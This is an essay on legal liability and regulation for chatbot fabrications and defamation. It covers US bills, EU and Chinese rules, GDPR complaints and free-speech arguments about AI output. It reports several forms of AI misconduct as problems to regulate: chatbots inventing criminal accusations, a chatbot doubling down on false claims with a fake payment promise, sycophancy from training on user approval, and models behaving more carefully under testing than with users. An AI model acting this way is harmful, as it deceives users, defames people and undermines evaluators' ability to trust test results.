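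Retraining could teach the model to avoid the accusation in many conversations, but perhaps not in all of them. Google's Bard declined to answer the plain question but fabricated misconduct by Henderson once a short instruction was added. A company that retested only the wording in the complaint could easily conclude that it had fixed the error when other wording would still produce it.

A rule could require the company to test reworded questions. If the company tried 300 varied versions and none produced the accusation, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar questions would. The test would need to include follow-up questions and insistent requests. The company would also have to repeat the test after updating the model, since new training could bring the error back.

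The law would then have to define what the company must stop. A duty covering only the exact sentence would be almost worthless, but if it covered every false statement about the complainant, one letter would make the company responsible for fabrications it could not have anticipated. A duty to prevent the same accusation in different words would be more workable, though people would still disagree about borderline cases.

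People can also misuse complaints. Henderson and colleagues point to the misuse of copyright notices, and to people who faked lawsuits and court judgments to get true information about themselves removed from the internet. Requiring companies to act on every complaint without checking it would make such fraud easier, but checking each one would require staff who could read court records and sometimes hear from the person who made the original accusation.

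To compare this approach with the others, suppose that warnings, records and complaint handling cost $1 million and that corrections prevent 100 of the 1,000 accusations. Suppose also that a safe harbor accepts any feedback program, and the company chooses a token one that costs $1 million and prevents 5 percent of the harm. Leaving out legal fees and assuming that every valid claim succeeds, the results are:

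| Rule | Company pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Negligence | $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| Strict liability | $16 million | $0 | $16 million |
| Warnings, records and correction after notice | $1 million | $18 million | $19 million |
| Safe harbor for any feedback program | $1 million | $19 million | $20 million |

Corrections perform poorly here partly because most errors are assumed to be isolated. If a model kept repeating a few damaging falsehoods, as Starbuck alleges Google's did, correcting them could prevent much more harm. The token safe harbor does no better than no liability, because the company spends as much on the program as the program saves.

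### What a reward might protect by mistake

A more demanding checklist would prevent token compliance, but it could remain in force after the technique it was written for became obsolete. If someone invented an output filter that cost $2 million and prevented half of the $20 million in harm, $10 million in harm would remain. If the feedback program then prevented 60 percent of that, it would save $6 million but cost $8 million, so the company should use only the filter. A safe harbor that specified human feedback would still encourage the company to spend $8 million on the less useful precaution.

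A checklist can also favor large companies. At the same error rate, a startup whose chatbot gives 10 million answers a year would produce ten false accusations and $200,000 of harm. Even a training program that prevented 60 percent of that harm would be worth only $120,000. Negligence law wouldn't require the startup to spend $8 million on the program, but without it the startup couldn't use the safe harbor. A larger rival that ran the program would be immune, even though its chatbot would have made a hundred times as many false accusations without the training. The law could extend protection to startups that build on a large developer's trained model, although a startup's own changes might undo some of that training.

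A safe harbor would be a mistake if it protected feedback that makes a model less accurate. If it required only that people judge the answers, it would cover the user ratings used to train OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. It would be better to base protection on which answers the developer rewarded. The law could, for instance, require annotators to have access to sources and to rank declining to answer above inventing an accusation.

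#### Conditions based on measured errors

The law could offer protection to any developer whose model had a low enough error rate, rather than list techniques. Developers could then use feedback, filters, retrieval or something new. The law would also have to require a minimum number of correct answers, or a model could qualify by refusing to discuss anyone. A test might include questions about private people with no public record, to detect fabrication, and questions about people with well-documented crimes, such as Richard Nixon's associates, to detect flattery or refusal.

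Rare errors are expensive to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model defamed people less than once per million answers, a company would have to check about 3 million answers and find no defamation. Testing questions that are especially likely to provoke false accusations would be more practical. If a model answered 3,000 such questions without making a false accusation, its rate on questions of that kind would probably be below one in 1,000. Regulators could use that figure to compare models, though it wouldn't reveal the rate in ordinary use.

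Developers might also train for the test, and a model trained to get high ratings from graders might be more careful in a test than with users. An independent tester could keep the questions secret, replace them often and include samples from real conversations. These steps would not guarantee an accurate result, which is a reason to give developers only partial immunity for passing.

The law could offer a smaller reward than a safe harbor. Compliance could create a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut by showing that the company ignored a cheap precaution. Or the law could shield a compliant developer from presumed and punitive damages but still make it pay for proven losses. The second option would give developers a reason to train well without leaving the most clearly injured people uncompensated for the remaining errors. Neither option would give companies as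 much certainty as a safe harbor.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered both rewards and new liability. The *RISE Act*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closest to a safe harbor. It would give developers immunity from civil liability for errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses an AI product while serving a client. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) lists physicians, lawyers, engineers and financial advisors as examples and says they would remain responsible for the advice they give.

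In return, the developer would have to publish documents about the model before release and keep them available. These would include the instructions and rubrics it gave to the human raters whose feedback trained the model, with some redactions allowed. According to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, developers would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or identifying a significant failure, and the immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

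The bill would therefore reward developers for disclosing how they use feedback, not for using it. A developer could tell its raters to prefer confident answers, publish that instruction and still qualify for immunity. Publication would at least let professionals and outside researchers see the instruction. But the immunity would not apply to most conversations with chatbots, including an ordinary user's question about a neighbor.

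The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury," and its definition of design includes training, testing and fine-tuning. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer's careless feedback training had injured someone's reputation.

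A plaintiff claiming a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. One obvious alternative is training that rewards models for abstaining rather than guessing. The plaintiff would not need to identify an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court could also infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Developers would dispute that inference, since even well-trained models sometimes fabricate information.

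A separate provision would make developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had "exercised all possible care." The bill does not clearly explain how this provision relates to the requirement of an alternative design. Compliance with safety regulations would be evidence in the developer's favor, but a court could still find a defect. Developers could not use their terms of service to limit liability unreasonably.

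The bill includes a finding that its rules operate "without implicating expressive speech," which is hard to reconcile with liability for false statements that damage reputations. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would also apply to suits filed after enactment over harm that happened before it. The threat of such suits can't improve the training of a model that has already caused the harm.

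Neither bill had advanced beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

#### Newer proposals

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers have to be. Developers who know only that they are liable for carelessness still don't know whether to buy the $8 million program.

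Several proposals would set a clearer standard, though mostly for dangers other than false speech. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a responsibility to design safe products.

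Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers and operators liable, including criminally, for hacking incidents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable if they failed to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Hacking is very different from defamation, but this standard resembles negligence.

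Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is much stricter. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, good feedback training would help a developer by reducing injuries, but it would not be a defense.

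### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has extended product liability to software. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers AI systems whether they run on a user's device or over the internet, and it treats their developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

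An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

Courts can also order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case, and they presume a defect if the developer refuses. This evidence could include records of feedback training, which might show that annotators had repeatedly flagged a dangerous kind of answer, or that the developer had tested a safer version.

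Careful training may keep the product from being defective, but it is not a defense in itself. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Individual countries may remove this defense, and it would rarely help with fabrication, which every developer knows about. A developer can also argue that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. So a company whose update made its chatbot dangerously sycophantic could not rely on the safety of the original version.

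The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover harm to reputation alone, so Walters could not have used it to sue over a false accusation of embezzlement. Someone who became clinically depressed after such an accusation might try, but would have to prove that the software was unsafe in the directive's sense. A company such as Wolf River Electric could not sue under the directive at all, because only individuals can claim compensation.

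Liability for false advice that causes an injury is less clear. Under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, even though software is. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the old law on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that its model's answers are information too. An injured user could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, and that it is defective if those answers are dangerous.

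Sarel criticized the 2022 proposals behind the directive for drawing an artificial line between harm caused by defective AI and other harm caused by AI. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive on AI liability to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Damage to reputation therefore remains mainly a matter for national law, and a Munich court has already held Google responsible under German law for its AI Overviews.

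## Could the law require it, and does any law do so?

Liability rules usually take effect only after someone is harmed and decides to sue. A regulator can instead tell developers in advance what to do. It could require a training method, set standards for the quality of human feedback, make developers disclose how they train their models, or require models to answer accurately.

China comes closest to regulating feedback training itself. It has detailed rules for the people who label training data, but these rules do not require developers to use RLHF. In the European Union, the AI Act makes developers document their training, and data protection law requires information about people to be accurate. The US federal government asks for truthful models when it buys AI.

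| Rules | Training method | Quality of human feedback | Disclosure | Accurate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI | Retraining is one listed response to illegal content | Detailed rules for labeling | Labeling rules, to inspectors | "Effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No required method | No standard | Documents for regulators and a public summary | No general duty |
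| EU data protection law | Regulators can order corrections | No standard | People can ask for their data | Personal data must be accurate |
| US federal purchasing | No required method | No standard | Documents for the buyer | Truthfulness as a contract term |

### China's rules on human labeling

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 8 applies "when manual tagging is conducted," meaning when people label training data, so a company that used no human labels would have no duties under it. A company that does use them must write clear labeling rules, assess the quality of the labels, spot-check their accuracy and train the annotators. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask the company to explain its labeling rules.

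An earlier draft, from April 2023, was much stricter about results. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report that it required generated content to be "true and accurate" and gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same illegal content again. After criticism, the government replaced the first requirement with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and dropped the deadline. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct.

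The final text still mentions retraining. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training." This is the closest the Measures come to ordering a developer to train its model in a certain way. The duty covers only illegal content, so an invented dissertation title would not trigger it, but a false accusation might, because the Measures prohibit both "fake and harmful information" and infringements of a person's reputation.

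#### The 2025 labeling standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt. It notes that reinforcement learning then makes answers like the bad examples less likely. That describes RLHF, and the definition also fits the comparisons that developers use for DPO. The standard regulates this work but does not require companies to do it.

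Annotators have to pass an exam before they start, and the company must retrain and retest them regularly or when the labeling rules change significantly. One person labels an item and another reviews it. An arbitrator settles disagreements, which could be frequent, since the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A supervisor checks a sample of everyone's work. For every corrected label, the company must record the old and new versions, who made each, and when.

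Several of the standard's provisions concern truth directly. Labeled answers must state facts accurately, including facts about history, geography and science. Reviewers must also check whether annotators have forced answers to unanswerable questions. That should keep some guesses out of the training data, but it does not address the main cause of fabrication. An annotator may be able to look up a stranger's birthday that the model never learned. The label is then correct, but the model should still abstain on similar questions. The standard does not require annotators to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer, the kind of scoring that greatly reduced errors in the Llama experiments.

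It also does not require companies to give annotators sources. The exam must cover the law, the labeling rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognize safety risks. A company could meet all of these requirements with annotators who have not learned how to check facts.

#### Accuracy and political content

The standard separates functional labels, which teach a model to perform tasks, from safety labels, which make its answers safer. If a spot check of functional labels finds inaccurate content, the company must redo the labeling. The consequence is much more severe if the check finds illegal or harmful content, because the company must then throw out the whole batch.

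For safety labels, a reviewer must approve every item, and the company must discard a batch if more than 5 percent fail. The standard recommends that safety labels make up at least 3 percent of the total. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) had recommended at least 30 percent of the labels used for fine-tuning. The draft's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

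A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 risks. The first group, violations of "socialist core values," includes inciting subversion, harming the national image, and spreading false and harmful information. Later groups include defamation and, for services such as medical information, content grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception."

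The labeling standard illustrates the last of these with a question about how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good answer explains that such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and the bad answer gives instructions for designing one. Scientific knowledge and mainstream opinion agree here, but they can conflict when most people believe a false rumor about someone. An accurate answer about a government failure could also count as harming the national image. In such cases, an annotator following the rules might have to prefer an evasive answer to a true one.

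The companion standard also sets numerical targets for the finished model. In a test of at least 1,000 questions, 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it is supposed to answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The standard sets no target for accuracy in general, and evaluators only check that the company has technical measures to improve it.

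Even the 90 percent target gives little protection against libel. The company draws its test from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and as few as 20 of those have to concern damage to someone's reputation. A test of 1,000 questions would then include about ten on reputation. A model could defame someone in all ten answers and still score 99 percent if it made no other mistakes.

These are recommended standards, not statutes. But the companion standard is meant to support the official filing and testing of services that can influence public opinion, so companies that must file have a strong reason to follow it. Its translators question how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

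#### A court's reading of the accuracy duty

A Chinese court has since considered what the duty to improve accuracy means. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot generated text insisting that it was right, promising to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

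Liang lost in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the Measures require companies to work toward accuracy, not to guarantee it. It also refused to apply strict product liability, because it considered generative AI a service. The company had warned users prominently, completed the required safety filings, and used measures that were common in the industry. Liang had not shown any actual loss.

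The court expects a company's technical measures to make its service about as reliable as the market average. Like a standard based on custom, this gives a developer little reason to train its models better than its competitors do. The court would demand more from services involving health or psychological counseling, and it said companies have stricter duties to review illegal content than content that is merely inaccurate.

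#### Rules for companion chatbots

Chinese rules for chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends, took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), developers must clean and label their training data and improve its safety through methods such as "negative sampling," which presumably means training on examples of unwanted content. They must also prevent their services from "excessively catering to users" and encouraging emotional dependency.

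The second requirement could discourage training on user approval, which contributed to sycophancy in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. A company that rewarded its chatbot for every thumbs-up might violate the rule despite using extensive human feedback. But the rules concern emotional manipulation more than factual agreement, and they exclude services that answer questions or help with work. They would not cover the lawsuit summary over which Mark Walters sued OpenAI.

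### European rules on documents and personal data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, describing the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk," must also describe how they adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

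A regulator could learn much more from these documents than developers tell the public. For example, a description of what a model was trained to optimize could show whether the developer scored abstention above a wrong answer or gave both the same score. The Act also requires a public summary of training content, but the summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI have published leave out such details.

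A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard form for the documentation. Its chapter on safety mentions fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as one of several possible precautions. Neither the Act nor the code requires RLHF or sets a maximum rate of fabrication for an ordinary chatbot. The Act does require "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to be appropriately accurate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems while keeping the documentation duties for general-purpose models.

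#### The accuracy of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to a duty of truth. Binns and Edwards (2024) explain in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that anyone who controls the processing of personal data must keep the data accurate. People can demand that a company correct false information about them or, in some circumstances, erase it. They can complain to a regulator instead of paying for a lawsuit, and they don't have to prove actual malice.

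In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer included correct details about his children and his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results, and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

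The demand for fine-tuning asks a regulator to enforce a rule about results by ordering OpenAI to train its model. If the regulator agreed, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI must correct only the murder story or also prevent other made-up claims about Holmen. Training the model to decline questions about people it has little information on could help with both.

Developers can argue that the GDPR does not apply to a model's internals. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took that view in 2024, reasoning that a language model contains only fragments of words and mathematical patterns, not statements about people. Binns and Edwards reply that computers always store information in forms that people can't read directly, and that patterns in language often carry facts about particular people. They cite research that located individual facts in specific parts of a model. But they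 concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no online presence, since the model may have learned nothing about them. Those people would have the weakest claim that the model itself holds false data about them, although it can still output invented claims when a user types their name.

Compliance is also difficult because a company cannot test every prompt that might reproduce a false statement. When Alexander Hanff complained in 2023 that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, OpenAI reportedly blocked prompts that mentioned his name. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models, but it apparently did not. An earlier complaint by noyb concerned a wrong date of birth, so the duty also covers errors that would never support a defamation suit.

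Early work by a task force of European regulators pointed toward milder remedies, such as explaining to users how the model generates text and warning them that it may be wrong. Binns and Edwards find these inadequate, because people will believe models more readily as they improve. They also note the limits of remedies that depend on individual complaints.

### What US agencies ask of vendors

President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars models that manipulate their answers in favor of what the order calls ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

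In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model such as a model card, and instructions for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some purchases, an agency can ask for more, including information about training after the base stage, the vendor's tests, and the model's hidden instructions.

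A vendor could use its annotators' instructions or its results on tests of fabrication to show that it takes truthfulness seriously. But the guidance sets no maximum error rate and does not require RLHF. The reporting channel collects human feedback without obliging the vendor to train on it. The order's direct effect stops at the government's own purchases, although a vendor that improves its model for federal customers may sell the same model to everyone. (Whether the government could impose such principles on all developers depends on free speech law.)

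The first principle is sensible, and its reference to uncertainty fits what the experiments on abstention found, but compliance is hard to measure. Without an agreed test, an agency has to judge truthfulness from the vendor's documents or from complaints, and it may notice a politically unwelcome answer more easily than an invented citation.

### Proposals for a duty of truthfulness

Two academic proposals go further than any of these rules. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) would hold AI systems to a standard based on what they say, regardless of intent. As a starting point, the paper suggests that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods," false statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. One kind of institution would evaluate systems before release, and another would judge disputed statements afterward.

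This standard would treat an error that is hard to detect differently from a reckless one. A model that repeated a reputable newspaper's false report of a conviction might have had no way to recognize the error, but a model that invented a stranger's conviction would have had no evidence for it. The standard would also become stricter as technology improved, because it compares a system with others of its time. A regulator could make this comparison by giving the disputed question to several leading models and checking whether most of them abstained.

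Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry about errors too small for anyone to sue over. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain subtle inaccuracies or misleading references, and argue that such answers could gradually damage science, education and public knowledge. They find that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly in particular sectors, and propose a broader duty for developers.

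They doubt that human raters' preferences are a reliable guide to truth, so a legal requirement to use RLHF would not satisfy them. The evidence on sycophancy supports this doubt. They would instead have developers align models with truth through open and democratic processes. That would make the choice of standards more legitimate, but a public process cannot check millions of individual answers, and a majority can be wrong about a fact.

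### A required method or a required result

#### Who decides what is true

If a rule requires accurate results, someone has to decide which answers are accurate. Evans and colleagues recognize that a government could capture the institutions they propose and use them for censorship. China's standards illustrate this danger, since the same annotators and tests are used to enforce both factual accuracy and political limits.

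If a law required companies to train AI with human feedback, annotators would still have to decide which answer is true, and whoever writes their instructions could tell them what to prefer. These decisions would be harder for the public to see because they would be spread across thousands of comparisons inside a company.

Limiting a result rule to facts that a public record can settle would reduce the risk. Court records could show that Holmen had no murder conviction without the government taking a view on history or politics. But such a rule would miss many false statements. Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google alleges that its AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, and such an accusation can be false even if no court has considered it.

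#### What an inspector could check

An inspector could verify compliance with most of China's annotation requirements from records such as labeling rules, exam results and logs. Under the companion standard, evaluators must review at least ten sets of task records to confirm that no one reviewed their own labels. Evaluators using the labeling standard also check whether the labeled answers are accurate, but that standard sets no error limit for functional labels.

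Accurate labels do not guarantee an accurate model, because the outcome also depends on how strongly the developer penalizes changes from the starting model. An inspector would have to examine the reward and the training settings as well as the labels, and could learn more by asking the finished model questions.

A test of ordinary factual questions can be small. With 200 randomly chosen questions, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. A regulator could easily detect a difference as large as the one between ordinary RLHF (58 percent wrong) and three-way scoring (21 percent wrong) in the Llama experiment. Such a test would miss rare libels, so a regulator could enforce a limit on general fabrication much more cheaply than a limit on defamation.

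#### When techniques change

Article 8 of China's Measures shows how quickly a rule about training methods can become outdated. It covers manual labeling, so a company could avoid it by replacing human annotators with an AI judge. The 2025 standard partly closes this gap by defining annotation to include automated work. If a company uses software to check its labels, people must check a sample of the software's results.

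A law that required human comparisons would make developers pay for them even if they trained their models by scoring answers against an existing answer key. If the comparisons rewarded confident answers, they could also undo part of the improvement from that training.

Rules that set required results adapt more easily to new techniques, but their tests and error limits need regular updating. China's companion standard requires companies to update their test questions at least once a month and to reassess a model after an important update. But the companies maintain the questions themselves, so they could choose ones their models already handle well.

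#### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A developer could comply with a training mandate before releasing such a model, and a regulator could certify that exact version. A user could then retrain a copy to make it less likely to abstain from answering, and the certificate would not cover the altered copy.

Later corrections are a bigger problem. If a regulator ordered the developer to fine-tune the model to stop it accusing Holmen of murder, the developer could release a new version but could not update copies already on other people's computers. Under China's companion standard, companies that put models on users' devices should add a filter and send safety updates whenever the device is online. That can work for a phone maker's own assistant, but a person who runs a downloaded model independently has no such connection to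 the developer.

The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from the duty to keep technical documentation, but not from the public summary, and it does not exempt models with systemic risk. China's Measures put the duties on whoever offers the service to the public, so a company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's open-weight model is responsible for the chatbot's answers. That company may have no records of how the original annotators worked, so it could not easily prove that it had complied with a rule about their training. A rule about results would be much easier to follow, because the company could test its chatbot, add filters or retrieval, and retrain the model if the error rate was too high. Neither kind of rule would do much about a private copy that no company operates.

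## Would free speech law allow such rules?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it limits lawsuits as well as regulations. Whether it covers a chatbot's answers depends partly on feedback training, because that is when a company most deliberately shapes what its model says. If this training makes the answers the company's own expression, a law dictating the training is like a law dictating how a newspaper reports, but if the training is closer to quality control in a factory, legislators have much more freedom to regulate it.

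Courts haven't settled whether free speech law allows such rules. They would probably allow liability for defamation and a voluntary safe harbor. They might not allow a duty to train with human feedback, and they would very likely strike down a duty to train toward answers the state approves.

### Why a false statement can still have protection

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. Four justices reasoned that falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection, and that the government could have exposed such lies with a public database of medal winners. They distinguished the statute from laws against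 defamation, fraud and perjury, which require more than a false statement. Two more justices reached the same result under a more lenient test.

When a chatbot invents the title of someone's dissertation, the falsehood is closer to Alvarez's lie than to libel. If AI output has the same protection as human speech, a law that fined developers for every false answer would be hard to defend.

Even defamation law must leave room for honest mistakes. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine had falsely reported that a Chicago lawyer had a criminal record. The Court considered false statements of fact worthless in themselves, but it worried that publishers who had to pay for every error would also avoid printing true statements. It therefore barred states from imposing liability without fault, but allowed them to require private plaintiffs to prove only negligence. A chatbot company that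 had to pay for every mistake might likewise have its chatbot refuse all questions about people's criminal records.

### The argument that AI output is protected

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the First Amendment generally protects what a model writes. They accept that a model has no rights and no self to express, and base the protection on the rights of the people who make and use it. Lemley and Henderson also helped write the 2023 proposal for a safe harbor.

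Developers choose what a model learns from and use human feedback to change its answers. Volokh and colleagues compare this to a publisher that hires reporters and sets procedures for them, and they see no reason for the law to treat the two differently. But they also see problems with the comparison. Hiring, firing and budgeting all influence what a company says, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those decisions. Nobody at the company has read most of the model's answers, and some would surprise the people who trained it. It would also be hard to decide how much human involvement is enough for the First Amendment to protect the answers.

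They think the question about developers may not need an answer, because users have a right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the rights of Americans who received propaganda from abroad, not on the rights of the foreign government that sent it. Readers likewise have a protected interest in Aristotle's books, although Aristotle has no constitutional rights. If a state restricted AI output that criticized the government or discussed abortion, users would lose arguments they might have found persuasive, regardless of who or what composed them.

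Users also have a right to speak, and many use chatbots to draft or edit their own writing. Several appeals courts have protected people who record the police in public, because a recording helps them tell others what happened. Volokh and colleagues would protect AI as a tool for speech in the same way.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects to the argument about listeners because an audience is not enough to make something speech without some intention to communicate. The crash of a falling tree, for example, is not speech even if someone hears it. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, answers a similar comparison between AI output and the sound in a seashell. Unlike a tree, a model has developers who design it to produce text that people understand and train it to favor some kinds of text over others.

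### The argument that it is not

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that protected speech requires a speaker who has First Amendment rights and is communicating something. He considers each possible speaker of AI outputs and concludes that none qualifies.

A developer can speak through software. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, and the designer had to keep the game's events consistent with its theme. The developer of a general chatbot wants nearly the opposite, a model that can write about anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, though probably no engineer at OpenAI has anything to say about it. The developer also has not failed if the model expresses an opinion that its engineers reject. Salib compares the times when the engineers happen to agree with the model to the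 two times a day when a stopped watch is right.

He then argues that developers couldn't easily make a chatbot carry their message even if they wanted to. They don't write the rules a model follows, and they can't predict its answer to a new question. RLHF changes a model's general tendencies but leaves most of what it learned in place, because larger changes would damage its ability to write. If a Buddhist developer trained a model to express Buddhist values, it would still answer questions about mathematics and the weather, and its answers might differ from the developer's opinions on other subjects, such as which Beatle is best.

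Salib compares such training to raising a child. A mother may teach her daughter to be kind, then hear the girl say she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand. Nobody would mistake the girl's remark for the mother's opinion.

Users usually don't qualify as the speaker either. Someone who asks for a haiku about pasta wants a poem they haven't thought of, so they are the audience until they adopt the poem, for instance by posting it. The model has no rights under current law, which denies First Amendment rights even to foreign citizens abroad. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so OpenAI can't have a speech right in the output that none of those people have.

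Salib would still give AI output some protection, under one of two weaker tests. If a court treats the output as speech by someone without rights, users have an interest in hearing it, but the government needs only a legitimate and genuine reason to restrict it. He takes this test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. If a court treats the output as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny. The law would have to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, be reasonably tailored to that interest, and leave people other ways to communicate.

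#### How much a developer controls

The experiments on feedback training give each side some support. Three-way scoring made the Llama model abstain far more often, so developers can have a lot of control over policies such as when to decline a question. They have much less control over individual sentences, and nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement.

A developer's claim to be speaking is therefore more convincing when the developer is defending a policy, such as a written instruction to present several views on abortion, than when it is defending a fabrication. The claim may also be awkward, because a company that calls its model's answers its own speech can hardly argue under Section 230 that they came from someone else. Volokh accepts this consequence and thinks the First Amendment generally protects AI output but Section 230 does not.

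Salib's argument also leaves open whether training a model is expressive, which is the question that matters most for a training mandate. He distinguishes training from a model's output and acknowledges that RLHF might be expressive. An annotator who rates an answer as harmful may be expressing an opinion about it, or may be acting more like an assembly-line worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe. Salib prefers the second description but doesn't defend it in the article. A court could agree with him about output and still find that a law dictating the ratings regulates speech.

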